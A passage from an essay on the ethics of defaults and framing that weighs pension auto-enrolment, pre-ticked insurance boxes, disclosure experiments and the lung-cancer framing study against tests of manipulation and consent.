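| Is the target worse placed to deliberate? | Probably not. She has the figures and a month to think, and she can reverse the choice cheaply. | Probably. She may not notice that she is buying anything, and the clock discourages her from checking. |
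| Are the influencer's reasons honest? | Yes, if the employer believes that most recruits should save and chose the rate with them in mind. | No. The tick implies a recommendation that nobody at the airline has any basis for making. |
| Could the target see the influence? | Yes. The letter describes the default and its purpose before any money leaves her pay. | Only in part. She can see the tick if she looks, but not the commission or how often passengers miss the box. |

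The airline might reply that its passengers were never going to deliberate. Nys and Engelen (2022) give this some support in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, arguing that people make most decisions through habits and hunches anyway, so critics cannot assume that someone would have chosen more rationally without the manipulator. But the airline can leave a passenger worse off without making her any less attentive. She pays £18 if she overlooks a ticked box, but nothing if she overlooks an empty one.

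Nys and Engelen think much of the problem lies in the designer's aims. They focus on websites that companies deliberately design to make money from their users, and they think manipulators usually hide both what they want and how they get it. That fits the airline, but wanting a profit doesn't by itself make the airline dishonest. It could leave the box unchecked, say that it earns a commission, and explain which passengers the insurance suits. It would still be trying to sell policies, but a passenger who bought one would know what she was doing.

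Small changes to either case can reverse the result. If the employer chose 5% to limit its own costs, called it the right rate for most people, and accepted opt-outs only by post, its default would have much the same faults as the ticked box. If the airline pre-selected free vegetarian meals for passengers who had asked for them on every earlier flight, hardly anyone would object. The tests also don't settle every pension scheme that resembles the good one, because a recruit who reads slowly or is new to the country's pension system may need more than a page of explanation and a month to decide.

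Lawyers and regulators call many designs like the airline's "dark patterns". *Regulating Dark Patterns* (Brenncke, 2023) cites a European Commission screening that found manipulative practices on 148 of 399 online shops. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers designs on online platforms that materially impair people's ability to make free and informed choices, "either on purpose or in effect". This resembles the first test, because a regulator can act on a design's effect without proving a motive. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive has a more specific rule for extra charges. A customer can reclaim an additional payment if the trader obtained it through an option she had to reject to avoid paying, rather than through her express consent.

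### The argument that some default is unavoidable

The employer must either enrol recruits who never reply or leave them out, and either rule is a default. Lichtenberg uses the same point to defend nudging in general. Even a cafeteria manager who arranges the food at random will affect what people eat. To allow only unplanned influences, she writes, is "to allow nature to take its bossy and often undesirable course". She concludes that nobody can have a duty to avoid influencing choices, because such influence is unavoidable.

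Some default is unavoidable. This excuses having one, but not the choice of a particular one, as the case of the man who bumped his rival off the subway car showed. Hansen and Jespersen add that although circumstances always affect choices, someone who designs a default to change what people do has intervened and is responsible for that intervention.

Hausman and Welch make the stronger claim that intentional shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another". Lichtenberg doubts that this describes a nudge, since a nudge leaves people free to choose otherwise. She also points out that people often want incompatible things. A recruit may want both a comfortable old age and a larger pay packet this month, so a default that favours saving goes against one of her desires and supports another. "Imposes" seems too strong for a scheme the recruit can leave in two minutes. It fits the airline better,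 since the airline takes money from passengers who may not want any insurance.

Hansen and Jespersen's reply does not favour opt-in over opt-out. Suppose the benefits manager knows from the research that under opt-in many people who want a pension will never join. If she keeps opt-in because it is cheaper for the firm, she has chosen a default for its effect just as deliberately as a manager who switches to automatic enrolment, and she is responsible for that choice. Whichever rule she picks, she needs a reason for it that she could honestly give to the people it affects.

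The argument helps the airline much less. Some rule must cover passengers who ignore the insurance question, but sellers do not ordinarily charge people for things they never asked for, and an empty box follows that practice. The airline has to give a reason for ticking the box in advance other than the need for some default.

### Active choice and what it costs

An influencer can often avoid relying on a default by requiring an answer. Sunstein, in *Autonomy by Default*, distinguishes mandatory active choosing from prompted choice. In mandatory active choosing, people must answer before they can get, say, a driving licence. In prompted choice, an official asks the question prominently, but a default still applies to those who ignore it. Even a mandatory question may need a fallback default because, as Lichtenberg notes, people can leave a box blank on a paper form.

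In the organ donation experiment, 79% of the group who had to choose agreed to donate, close to the 82% under opt-out and far above the 42% under opt-in. This suggests that the opt-in rule kept many willing people from agreeing. However, the participants were answering an online question, and being asked directly may have made some feel they ought to say yes.

Active choice makes people more likely to notice the decision, but it also takes their time. Sunstein calls this a "bandwidth tax" and considers it an intrusion on autonomy in itself. He would prefer states to register voters automatically and to enroll poor children in the free school meals that American law gives them. A parent gains nothing from having to ask for a meal her child is already entitled to. The philosopher Sarah Conly, whom Lichtenberg quotes, hates having to review her options for health insurance, pensions, mortgages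 and credit cards, and many people would agree.

Sunstein insists on active consent where people would lose money or part of their bodies, or where the state would record something like their religion. His example is a tax authority that sends 1% of everyone's after-tax income to a charity unless they object, and he reports that strong majorities in several countries disapprove of charitable donations by default. That principle counts against the insurance box, because the passenger loses £18. Sunstein accepts automatic enrolment in pensions, presumably because the money still belongs to the employee. But a recruit struggling with this month's rent can't use that money now, so the employer should give refunds quickly.

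We can compare these arrangements using an invented firm with 100 staff, of whom 60 would join its pension if they thought it over and 40 would not. An employee is misplaced if she is enrolled but would have chosen not to join, or is not enrolled but would have chosen to.

| Arrangement | Enrolled | Left out, but would join on reflection | Enrolled, but would not join on reflection | Misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
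| Opt-in | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Opt-out | 85 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Active choice | 62 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Active choice misplaces the fewest people, and opt-in does slightly better than opt-out. But one kind of error may cost more than the other. Suppose someone wrongly left out loses £600 in employer contributions, while someone wrongly enrolled loses £100 before she notices and leaves. Opt-in then costs the staff £12,000, opt-out £2,500 and active choice £2,300. If active choice also takes each of the 100 staff an extra quarter of an hour, worth £5, its cost rises to £2,800 and opt-out becomes the cheapest. A clearer form that people could complete in five minutes would make active choice the cheapest again.

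These figures measure whether people end up with the outcome they would want, but not whether they thought about the choice. Opt-out correctly enrols all 60 people who would want to join, but the table would be the same whether they had studied the letter or thrown it away. A personnel manager who secretly guessed what each employee would want, and guessed right every time, would also misplace nobody, even though her staff had no part in the decision. The figures can help a firm decide which arrangement serves its employees best, but they cannot show whether the firm manipulated those employees.

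A real firm would also struggle to find out who belongs in the 60. It could interview its staff, but someone already in the scheme may see leaving as a loss and say she wants to stay, even though she would not have joined from outside. The firm would do better to explain both options and then ask people before placing them in or out of the scheme.

### When the default matches what a person values

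Suppose a default gives a recruit exactly the pension she would have chosen, and her employer explained it honestly. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch argues that her autonomy is still missing something. He divides autonomy into sovereignty, which a person has if the decision is hers to make, and non-alienation, which she has if the result fits her deepest commitments. The recruit has both, since she can leave whenever she likes and the scheme suits her.

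In Enoch's own example, a man keeps kosher but is weak-willed about bacon. A cafeteria owner who knows that people tend to take food at eye level puts the bacon somewhere else, and the man walks past it. He could have taken it, and he has kept to his commitments, but the fact that the choice was his does not explain why he kept to them. Enoch compares him with a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke. The archer's skill does not explain the hit, so the hit is not the achievement it would otherwise have been. Similarly, a good explanation of why the recruit is saving 5% of her pay has to mention the default.

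One objection is that every choice has outside causes. The man might also have resisted the bacon because a colleague had been kind to him that morning. Enoch replies that he is concerned with what explains a choice, and that most causes are too unremarkable to belong in the explanation. He can therefore also accept that no place for the bacon is neutral and still say that intention matters. If the owner had moved the bacon for no particular reason, its position would usually not be worth mentioning in the explanation, and the man would have lost little or no autonomy.

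Enoch admits that it is hard to say what makes a cause worth mentioning, and this is the weakest part of his account. An economist comparing two firms would say the recruit saves because of the default. A friend who had watched her check the figures against her budget would say she saves because she wants to. It seems odd that her autonomy should depend on who is asking. A better question is whether she would have left if the rate had not suited her. If she had read the letter and would have acted on it, her own judgement still helps to explain why she stayed. Enoch can accept much of this, because he thinks autonomy comes in degrees and that the more strongly a default influences the result, the more it reduces autonomy.

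In the invented firm, 40 people would have joined even under opt-in, so automatic enrolment may have made little difference to them. Another 20 wanted a pension but would never have signed up for one themselves. On Enoch's view, these 20 have got what they value largely because of somebody else's design. Most of them would probably consider that a minor drawback compared with having a pension.

The objection also applies to defaults people know about. A cafeteria could announce at the door that it puts salads at eye level, and Enoch would say that a diner who then picks one is less autonomous than if she had chosen it unprompted for her health. He grants that disclosure reduces this loss of autonomy. Experiments can test whether people still follow disclosed defaults, but not whether those who do are less autonomous, as Enoch claims.

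On Enoch's account, a nudge wrongs someone only if the influencer owed her a choice free of that kind of influence, which depends on their relationship. In his example, a man waits until his partner has had a good dinner to bring up their holiday, because he knows she will be more agreeable. He probably owes her better than that if he does it every time, but there is nothing wrong with smiling when he asks. An employer owes its staff honest figures and an easy way to opt out, but it is less clear that it owes them the chance to overcome their own inertia.

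### When a manipulative default may be justified

Some defaults remain mildly manipulative because nobody has explained them to the people they affect. Dowding and Oprea regard manipulation as pro tanto wrong, so even a mild case needs justification.

Consent is the clearest test. T. M. Wilkinson argues that a manipulative nudge does not reduce a person's autonomy if she has agreed to it, as when someone asks a trainer to trick her into exercising more. An employee could likewise ask her employer to raise her retirement contributions whenever her pay rises, without consulting her each time. Her consent would not cover a default that moved her savings into the employer's own shares. In *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, Sunstein (2025) also treats consent as important, and thinks even well-meant manipulation can undermine autonomy and dignity if people have not agreed to it.

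A government cannot ask every citizen about every default. Dowding and Oprea suggest that it should be guided by how its citizens weigh autonomy against welfare, so a default might be acceptable in Sweden and unacceptable in the United States. This is a sensible guide to what a population will tolerate, but a poor substitute for consent. A Swede who cares a great deal about making her own decisions does not consent to a default just because her neighbours care less about making theirs. The government can give her less reason to complain by making the default easy to discover and opt out of.

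A default may also be justified because the alternatives are worse. Dowding and Oprea would compare it with the most likely policy that does not involve a nudge. If a ministry would otherwise run advertisements that exaggerate poverty among pensioners, an unexplained default may be the less manipulative way to increase saving. But the default should also be compared with less likely alternatives. The ministry could write to people and explain the default, which would cost little and remove most of the objection. A default should therefore go unexplained only if there is a reason why nobody could explain it.

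Dowding and Oprea's remaining condition is that the same standards apply to the state and to business. Mark White judges businesses more leniently, partly because a customer who dislikes one coffee shop's tricks can go to another, and partly because a business does not claim to know what is good for her. Dowding and Oprea reply that she can leave only if she notices the tricks and has somewhere better to go. They also see no reason why manipulating people for their own good should be worse than manipulating them for profit.

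The same three tests can give different results for a state pension default and an airline's insurance box, because the pension default may benefit the people it affects, while the insurance box mainly benefits the seller. But a tax authority that pre-ticked a donation on its online form would be no more justified than the airline. White's point about competition is still relevant, because it concerns how easily people can escape an influence. That depends on the market as much as on who owns the website. A passenger whose route has only one airline is not much freer to leave than a taxpayer.

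## What experiments show when a default is disclosed

If a default works only while people fail to notice it, telling them about it should remove its effect. Bovens suspected something similar when he wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark". In 2011, a House of Lords committee thought direct disclosure was ethically better but was willing to accept nudges that a perceptive person could detect, partly because fuller openness might make them less effective.

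An employer that automatically enrols recruits in its pension is relying on their ignorance if most of them would leave on learning why they were enrolled. If most would stay, the employer loses little by telling them, so it has less excuse not to.

### Disclosed defaults in advance directives

An advance directive is a document in which a person states which medical treatments she would want if she became too ill to say. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked people to complete a hypothetical one online. They emailed 4,872 people, either alumni of Carnegie Mellon University or *New York Times* readers who had agreed to hear from researchers. They give the number of participants as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another, without explaining the difference. The participants were about 50 years old on average, more educated than Americans in general, and unpaid.

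Participants first chose an overall goal: to live as long as possible, to relieve pain and suffering, or to leave the decision to others. They then made similar choices about cardiopulmonary resuscitation, dialysis, a feeding tube, intensive care and a mechanical ventilator. The researchers had already ticked an answer to each question. They randomly gave some people a form whose ticks favoured prolonging life and others a form that favoured comfort. To change an answer, a participant had to tick a different one and initial it.

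Some participants learned about the defaults before they filled in the form, and others only afterwards. The message explained what a default is and which answers were already ticked on each of the two versions of the form, which had opposite defaults. It did not explain how the defaults were likely to affect people's choices. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked, so they could revise their answers.

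The table shows the percentage who chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| What participants knew | Comfort default | Prolong default | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, before they knew about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| First form, when they already knew | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Second form, after they learned late | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |
| Second form, when they had known from the start | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 |

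The default still affected choices when it was disclosed, but the gap on the first form was about two-fifths smaller among people who knew about it. Loewenstein and colleagues say only that the warning "may have weakened" the default. Among people who knew beforehand, the effect was statistically significant for dialysis and for the average of the five treatments, but not for any of the other four treatments alone. The results are therefore good evidence that disclosure did not eliminate the effect, but much weaker evidence that it made little difference.

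The defaults had no detectable influence on the overall goal. More than 75% of participants chose comfort, whichever form they received and whatever they knew about it. In an earlier study of real directives, defaults did change patients' overall goal. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that their own well-educated participants had firmer views about that goal than those patients did. Most people have probably thought about whether they would want a long life even if it meant pain, but few have a settled opinion on feeding tubes.

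The message mentioned the opposite default, so participants had little reason to take their own default as a recommendation. This was much like telling new employees that a coin toss had set their pension contribution. Even so, roughly one in ten answers about the treatments depended on which form a person got.

### Disclosing the purpose and the likely effect

Perhaps these participants kept their defaults because nobody had told them how defaults influence people. *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) reports seven experiments with fuller disclosures. In one, students imagined joining a social network. Those who had to opt out of sharing their information read that people are more likely to agree to a request in this format, and that the company had chosen it to "nudge" them towards sharing. Those who had to opt in read the reverse.

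The table gives the average number of items people chose in four of the experiments, combining those who saw the disclosure before choosing with those who did not.

| What people chose | Participants | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information to share on an imagined network, up to 20 items | 363 | 4.81 | 6.41 |
| Surveys to complete for small real payments | 429 | 7.03 | 9.56 |
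| Upgrades to an imagined flat, up to 14 | 779 | 4.49 | 8.76 |
| Energy-saving upgrades to an imagined flat, after the landlord stated his motive, up to 14 | 817 | 5.53 | 11.22 |

Disclosure did not detectably change the gap between opt-in and opt-out in any of the four. The researchers also gave away hot chocolate on a university campus. Without disclosure, 100% of people took whipped cream when it was the default and 6% when it was not. With a sign explaining that people tend to stick to defaults, and that the servers wanted to encourage a healthier or a more indulgent choice, the figures were 90% and 2%.

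People did take in at least some of what they read. In the first experiment with flats, which offered both energy-saving and luxury upgrades, disclosure reduced the average number of luxury upgrades people chose from 6.12 to 4.88. The reduction was about the same under opt-in and opt-out, so the default had as much effect as before. Participants also rated the arrangement as slightly fairer when the landlord disclosed it, at 5.58 against 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

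In the second experiment with flats, the landlord said he wanted tenants to choose the upgrades either to help the environment or to get himself a tax break. He explained the effect of the default either before or after they chose. Tenants who heard the explanation before choosing rated his conduct as more ethical (4.98 against 4.42) and were more willing to deal with him again (4.71 against 3.95). Tenants preferred the landlord who cared about the environment and chose more upgrades from him, but the default was about equally strong for both landlords. A self-interested landlord could therefore admit his motive, gain some goodwill, and still sell more upgrades by making them the default.

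### Whether disclosure can strengthen a default

*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024, *Behavioural Public Policy*), a review of the experiments, found only one study of a default with real consequences in which disclosure weakened the effect. In that study, participants could give part of a 50-cent bonus to charity, and the share who did so fell from 62% to 50% when they knew about the default. In several other experiments, at least one version of the disclosure made people more likely to comply. *Nudging*, a CESifo working paper, reports the same result from an experiment with 623 people, though the effect differed between fast and slow decision-makers.

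*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications, 88% of them about defaults. On average, people followed a nudge more often when a message disclosed it. But this effect disappeared when the analysis included only studies that had a group with no nudge.

That group is important because a disclosure can influence people by itself. Suppose 40 people in 100 agree to answer extra questions when there is no default, 50 agree when "yes" is already ticked, and 60 agree when a message also explains that the ticked answer will help the researchers. The message may have strengthened the default, or it may have been a polite request that would have persuaded ten more people even without the default. Michaelsen describes an experiment in which the message alone had a slightly larger effect than the default alone. The claim that disclosure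 strengthens defaults is therefore not well supported, but there is better evidence that disclosure usually leaves much of a default's effect in place.

Researchers have also asked people whether they felt pressured or manipulated. Michaelsen reports that most of these studies found no increase in these feelings after disclosure, and one found a minor increase. This is reassuring about people's experience, but someone who cannot tell how a default affected her choice may not feel manipulated even if she was.

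Many surveys that seem to show people prefer open influence compare policies that differ in more than openness. For example, one found more support for telling employees about the benefits of a medical plan than for enrolling them in it by default. Respondents may have preferred the first policy because it was more open, or because it let employees sign up themselves. To separate these reasons, a survey would have to describe the same default with and without a disclosure.

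### Weaknesses in the experiments

Most of the choices were hypothetical or involved little money. Answers in the advance-directive study did not affect anyone's treatment, and the online workers in Steffel and colleagues' experiment earned two cents for each extra survey. People may not bother to resist an influence when so little depends on it. Michaelsen mentions one exception, a study that nudged participants to give away €8 of their €10 participation fee. Disclosure made no significant difference there either, but €8 is still a small sum compared with a lifetime of pension contributions.

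The researcher usually set the default, and following it often meant doing the researcher a favour. Many participants came from online panels, where they depend on researchers to approve their work and pay them. One disclosure told people that following the default would "guarantee" that the team could accomplish its research objectives. People who complied after reading that may have been trying to please the researcher, and they might respond quite differently to a message from an employer or an airline.

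Many participants did not understand the disclosure, or never read it. In several studies Michaelsen cites, about half or fewer correctly answered simple multiple-choice questions about what it said. In two experiments by one team, about a third of people noticed a pre-selected option without any disclosure, and almost 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out. If disclosure doesn't change a default's effect in such a study, we learn little about how people behave once they know about the default, because many people in the "disclosed" group didn't know about it and some in the other group did. This objection applies less to Steffel and colleagues' results, since the disclosures changed how people judged the landlord.

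Researchers also use "transparent" to mean different things. Michaelsen cites a count of nine kinds of information that disclosures have contained, including who set the default and why. He proposes that a disclosure meant to prevent manipulation should at least tell people that there is an attempt to influence them and in which direction. The message in the advance-directive study arguably fell short of this. It described the ticked answers but did not say that anyone wanted participants to keep them, and in fact nobody wanted them to.

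Many of the samples were small. In about a dozen of the experiments that Bruns and colleagues list, the main comparison involved 100 to 150 people. With 103 people split about equally into two groups, and about half of them choosing the default, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is roughly plus or minus 19 percentage points. Such a study could easily miss a disclosure effect that reduced take-up by 10 points.

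Testing whether disclosure changes the effect of a default is harder still, because the researcher has to compare the gap between opt-in and opt-out with disclosure to the gap without it, and each gap has its own error. If 400 people are split equally among the four conditions, the margin of error on that comparison is about 20 percentage points. The study could then find "no significant difference" even if disclosure had halved a default effect of 30 points. Combining studies reduces this error but doesn't fix the unread messages and trivial choices that most of them share.

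### What persistence after disclosure shows

If people understand a disclosure and still follow the default, the default did not depend on concealment, so an influencer cannot justify secrecy by saying the default would not work without it. An employer that believes in its pension scheme can give its reasons for the default in the enrolment letter and expect most recruits to stay enrolled. If it still prefers to say nothing, a judge can ask whether it is hiding something else.

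People may keep a disclosed default because they endorse it, because they never get round to changing it, or because they cannot correct for its influence. So if a default still affects choices after disclosure, that does not show that people deliberated well.

The explanation most favorable to the influencer would be that people endorse the default option. They can't simply have wanted it all along, because random assignment gives each group a similar mix of people, and the groups still chose differently. But a default can draw someone's attention to an option that she then approves of. Some evidence fits this explanation: making energy-saving upgrades the default raised the average number chosen by about 5.1, compared with 3.4 for luxury upgrades, and people thought that the energy-saving ones did more for society. In the advance-directive study, though, both groups knew that the opposite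 option could just as easily have been ticked for them, so trust in whoever chose the default is an unlikely explanation.

Inertia is less likely to explain the answers on the second form in that study, since everyone had to fill it in from scratch. People who had learned late about the default still differed by 11 points. Loewenstein and colleagues think the ticks may have changed how participants thought about the treatments, but they also allow that participants may have been too lazy to think again or may have wanted to be consistent. Someone who has just declined dialysis may feel foolish asking for it five minutes later.

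Steffel and colleagues think that people are mainly unable to correct for a default. In their view, people use the default as the point of comparison, so they first think of reasons to keep it, and knowing this does not tell them how to stop. To test this, they asked some participants to write brief notes on why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item in the flat. Participants who had to opt out chose 4.39 more upgrades than those who had to opt in when they only read the disclosure, and 2.38 more when they also wrote notes. In a separate study, making people wait at least 60 seconds before choosing did not reduce the effect.

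Another experiment compared people who wrote their notes before choosing with people who wrote them afterwards. The default effect was 1.97 upgrades for those who wrote first and 3.49 for those who wrote later. Those who wrote first also gave a more even mix of reasons for and against the default, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

These results make inability a plausible explanation but do not establish it. A person can sit through a minute's pause without thinking about the choice, and the participants who had to wait took only about half a minute longer on average. Writing notes may have worked because it got people to think about imaginary taps and light bulbs for the first time, in which case they had lacked interest. Writing notes also removed less than half of the default's effect.

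The explanation matters for the first test. A recruit who accepts the employer's reasons is no less able to deliberate, and inertia does her little harm if she can opt out easily. But if she can't correct for the default even when she knows about it, the letter hasn't made it easier to resist.

An airline could therefore say beside its pre-ticked insurance box that it ticked the box to sell more policies. That would be more honest, and some passengers would untick the box, but others would probably still buy insurance they did not want. *Managing Defaults*, Steffel and colleagues' summary of their work for marketers, concludes that disclosure alone does not seem to protect consumers from defaults that take advantage of them. It suggests asking people to consider the case for both options before they choose.

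### A design that could separate the explanations

A trial with a real pension could test the explanations one at a time. Suppose a large employer consults two advisers who sincerely disagree, one recommending that recruits contribute 4% of their pay and the other 8%. A random draw decides which rate each recruit starts on. The researchers divide the recruits into four groups, and each group gets everything the previous one got plus one more thing. Within each group, they measure the gap between the share of recruits who end up choosing 8% after starting on 8% and the share who do so after starting on 4%. The gaps in the table are invented.

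| Group | What is new for this group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| A | A letter that names the default rate, explains that people tend to keep defaults, and gives one adviser's reasons for the rate | 30 |
| B | The other adviser's reasons for the other rate, and the news that a draw decided between them | 24 |
| C | A form with neither rate marked, which recruits must complete | 14 |
| D | A request to write down a reason for each rate before completing the form | 6 |

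Recruits in group B have the same information whichever rate they start on, so the fall from 30 to 24 would suggest that 6 points of the effect came from people accepting one adviser's reasons or trusting the adviser. In group C, keeping the default takes as much effort as changing it, so inertia would account for a further 10 points. Writing down reasons for both rates removes 8 more, as Steffel and colleagues would expect if people cannot balance the options without help. The remaining 6 points could come from a wish to be consistent or an influence that writing does not correct.

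The trial could include a fifth group whose members do everything group C does and also write for a few minutes about something unrelated, such as why they took the job, to check whether writing itself makes people more alert. Every group should answer the same attention-check questions, because Michaelsen warns that if researchers exclude people for misunderstanding a message that only some groups received, the groups they compare will no longer contain similar people. The letter to group A leaves out the draw, so the employer should tell those recruits about it within a month and let them change their rate without losing money.

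The trial would also have to be large. The researchers would need about 1,200 recruits on each starting rate in each group, or nearly 10,000 for the four groups in the table, to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point fall between two of the gaps. Few employers hire that many people in a year, but a national pension provider could run the trial across many firms. The order of the steps would affect the result, since people who have written down their reasons may also be less prone to inertia. The researchers could check this by giving some recruits the writing task without the new form.

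## Applying the tests to framing

An employer can avoid relying on a default by asking every recruit to tick a box, but a surgeon can't avoid framing, because she has to choose some words to describe a risk. A rule against false statements doesn't help her choose between two true descriptions.

Her patient is also less likely than a recruit to notice the influence. A recruit can see both the ticked box and the empty one, but a patient who hears one wording rarely hears the other. A default can also decide for someone who never opens the letter, while a frame affects only people who take in what they hear. The worry with framing is that it distorts their deliberation.

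### The lung-cancer experiment

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many people in 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died.

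| | Surgery, survival wording | Surgery, mortality wording | Radiation, survival wording | Radiation, mortality wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During or just after treatment | 90 live | 10 die | All live | None die |
| By the end of one year | 68 alive | 32 dead | 77 alive | 23 dead |
| By the end of five years | 34 alive | 66 dead | 22 alive | 78 dead |

The choice is hard with either wording because radiation kills nobody during treatment and leaves more people alive after one year, but surgery leaves more alive after five years.

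Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that, given a choice between surgery and radiation, 18% of the 247 people who read survival figures preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read mortality figures. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the wording decided the choice of at least 26 people in every 100. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

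Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, give the original shares for surgery as 75% and 58%. The experiment had several versions, which may explain the discrepancy. They repeated it with 150 students in Milan and found a much larger effect: 81.3% chose surgery after reading the survival figures, and 20.0% after reading the mortality figures. The framing affected students of medicine and statistics as well as everyone else.

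The students' comments suggested a reason. The 32 people who have died by the end of the first year include the 10 who died during surgery, but some students added the figures together. One calculated that surgery killed 108 patients in every 100 and radiation 101, noticed that something was wrong, and chose radiation anyway. The correct totals after five years are 66 for surgery and 78 for radiation. Macchi and Zulato then ran a second experiment, with 180 people, in which one version listed only the new deaths at each stage (for surgery 10, then 22, then 34). The framing effect disappeared in that version.

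Part of the most famous result on medical framing may therefore come from a misunderstanding. A leaflet that used the same figures could still mislead patients, because readers who added up the deaths came away with a false belief about which treatment kills more people in the long run, even though every figure was true. But bad arithmetic can't explain why anyone would react differently to "90% survive" and "10% die", since there is nothing to add up.

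Reviews of the wider research disagree about how much framing matters. *A systematic review of the effects of positive versus negative framing* covered 12 studies of cancer treatment decisions and found the effect consistently in people who did not have cancer. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined 35 studies of 16,342 people and concluded that positive or negative wording may have little if any effect on health behaviour. The Cochrane review also covered messages urging people to take steps such as going for screening, so it does not directly contradict the research on surgery and radiation. Wording may also change which treatment people pick on a questionnaire more easily than it changes what they do about their own health.

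A surgeon should not assume that her wording will sway a quarter of her patients. But if she chose the wording to steer them, she cannot defend it by pointing out that such wordings often fail, because the test of her reasons depends on what she was trying to do.

### Whether it is a mistake to respond to a frame

Tversky and Kahneman think people make an error when their choice changes with the wording. They appeal to a principle they call invariance: if someone would agree on reflection that two descriptions are of the same problem, she should make the same choice under both, even if she has not yet reflected. They regard this principle as so basic that theories of rational choice usually assume it without stating it.

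Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, reply that the patient learns both that 90% survive and that her surgeon chose to put it that way. The survival rate is the same in either wording, but the surgeon's choice of wording may tell her something more about the operation. They call this information leakage. In their view, invariance should apply only to descriptions from which a listener could draw the same relevant conclusions, including conclusions from the speaker's choice of words.

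Researchers tested whether speakers' wording follows a pattern by asking people to roll a die six times and describe the result. Some had a die with five white sides and one black, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times out of six, 83% of those with mostly white dice described the outcome by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those with mostly black dice. People tend to mention whatever is more common than they expected.

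Listeners pick up on the pattern. In another experiment, participants had one full glass of water and one empty one, and poured water from one into the other. They were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full when the researchers asked for "a half-empty cup" than when the researchers asked for "a half-full cup". Sher and McKenzie also cite earlier studies in which speakers were more likely to mention a treatment's mortality rate if it was higher than usual, and listeners who heard the mortality rate inferred that it was higher than usual.

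This makes it reasonable to respond to a frame. Suppose half of all operations are safer than usual and half are riskier, and surgeons describe 80% of the safer ones but only 40% of the riskier ones in terms of survival, and the rest in terms of deaths. Out of 100 operations, patients will hear about survival for 40 safer ones and 20 riskier ones, and about deaths for 10 safer ones and 30 riskier ones. A patient who hears "survive" can therefore conclude that her operation has a 67% chance (40 out of 60) of being safer than usual. If she hears "die", the chance is 25% (10 out of 40). The same reasoning works whenever speakers use a wording more often in one situation than in another.

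A frame can also reveal what the speaker thinks. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a research team to a supervisor. Some had read that the team was brilliant and others that it was incompetent, but both groups were given the same success rate. Those who had read about the brilliant team were much more likely to describe it by its successes than by its failures. A listener who hears about successes can reasonably take that framing as a mild recommendation, much as a recruit may take a default as advice.

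The argument has limits, some of which Sher and McKenzie acknowledge. They claim that leaked information justifies the direction in which people's preferences shift, but people could still shift too far or not far enough. They also say that there is too little evidence about choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. The lung-cancer experiment is another problem for their argument, because it used the same wording for both treatments. If "die" suggests that a treatment is unusually dangerous, it suggests this about radiation as much as about surgery. Physicians also presumably know more than patients about typical death rates and so have less to learn from the wording, but it swayed them just as much.

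Under the test of deliberative position, information leakage counts in favour of some frames and against others. If the surgeon says "90% survive" because the operation is safer than most, or because she sincerely recommends it, her patient has learned something true and is better placed to decide. If she instead describes every operation in terms of survival because more patients then agree, her wording carries no information about this one, and the chance that it is safer than typical is still 50%. A patient who doesn't know her habit will put that chance at 67%. The surgeon has said nothing false, but she has given him a false belief through a reasonable inference from her wording.

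She can avoid this by stating openly what her wording might otherwise suggest. If she says, "Ninety in 100 people survive this operation, which is about average for surgery of this kind, and I would recommend it," he has much less to infer from her choice of words.

### Whether framing undermines consent

Hanna's case against relying on consent starts from the patient who would give up her right not to be operated on under one wording but keep it under the other. Both wordings give her morally relevant information. Hanna finds it hard to believe that the surgeon's permission to operate could depend on something as trivial as how he asked the question. He concludes that we should doubt the importance of consent, and that doctors may frame options to steer patients towards the medically better one. The philosopher Eric Chwang agrees that framing undermines consent in medicine, but thinks doctors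 should try to remove the effects of framing.

*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* rejects Hanna's argument because people often consent for trivial reasons. If a waiter mentions the salad special and a customer orders it, he should bring it to her, even if she would have ordered the steak had he mentioned that instead. Hanna could reply that influences invalidate consent only if they ought to be irrelevant to the decision. The paper answers that competent adults have a right to be inconsistent, and that others may not override their choices merely because those choices are irrational.

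The waiter's case differs from the surgeon's because the customer lacked a fact, having never heard about the steak, and because a bad lunch does not matter much. But the paper is right that "she would have chosen otherwise" is not enough to invalidate consent, because the same reasoning would invalidate refusal. A patient who says no after hearing "10% die" might have agreed after hearing "90% survive", and nobody thinks the surgeon may therefore ignore her refusal.

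The paper's defence of framing also goes too far in two places. It claims that a frame cannot deceive because both wordings contain the same information. But listeners draw inferences from the choice of wording, and these can mislead them, as in the case of the surgeon who always talks about survival. The paper also argues that doctors need not tell patients about framing, any more than they need to tell them the room number of the operating theatre, because knowing about it would not change its effect. But a patient who learned that her surgeon chose the wording to fill an operating list might well ask for a second opinion, even if "90% survive" still sounded reassuring.

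It is therefore better to judge the validity of consent separately from the surgeon's conduct. A hospital can usually rely on the signature of a competent patient who had accurate figures, but the surgeon may still have manipulated her. She might have chosen differently had she heard the other figure, so the surgeon has reason to give it to her and ask whether it changes her mind. If it does, she needs more discussion before the operation.

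### Giving both figures

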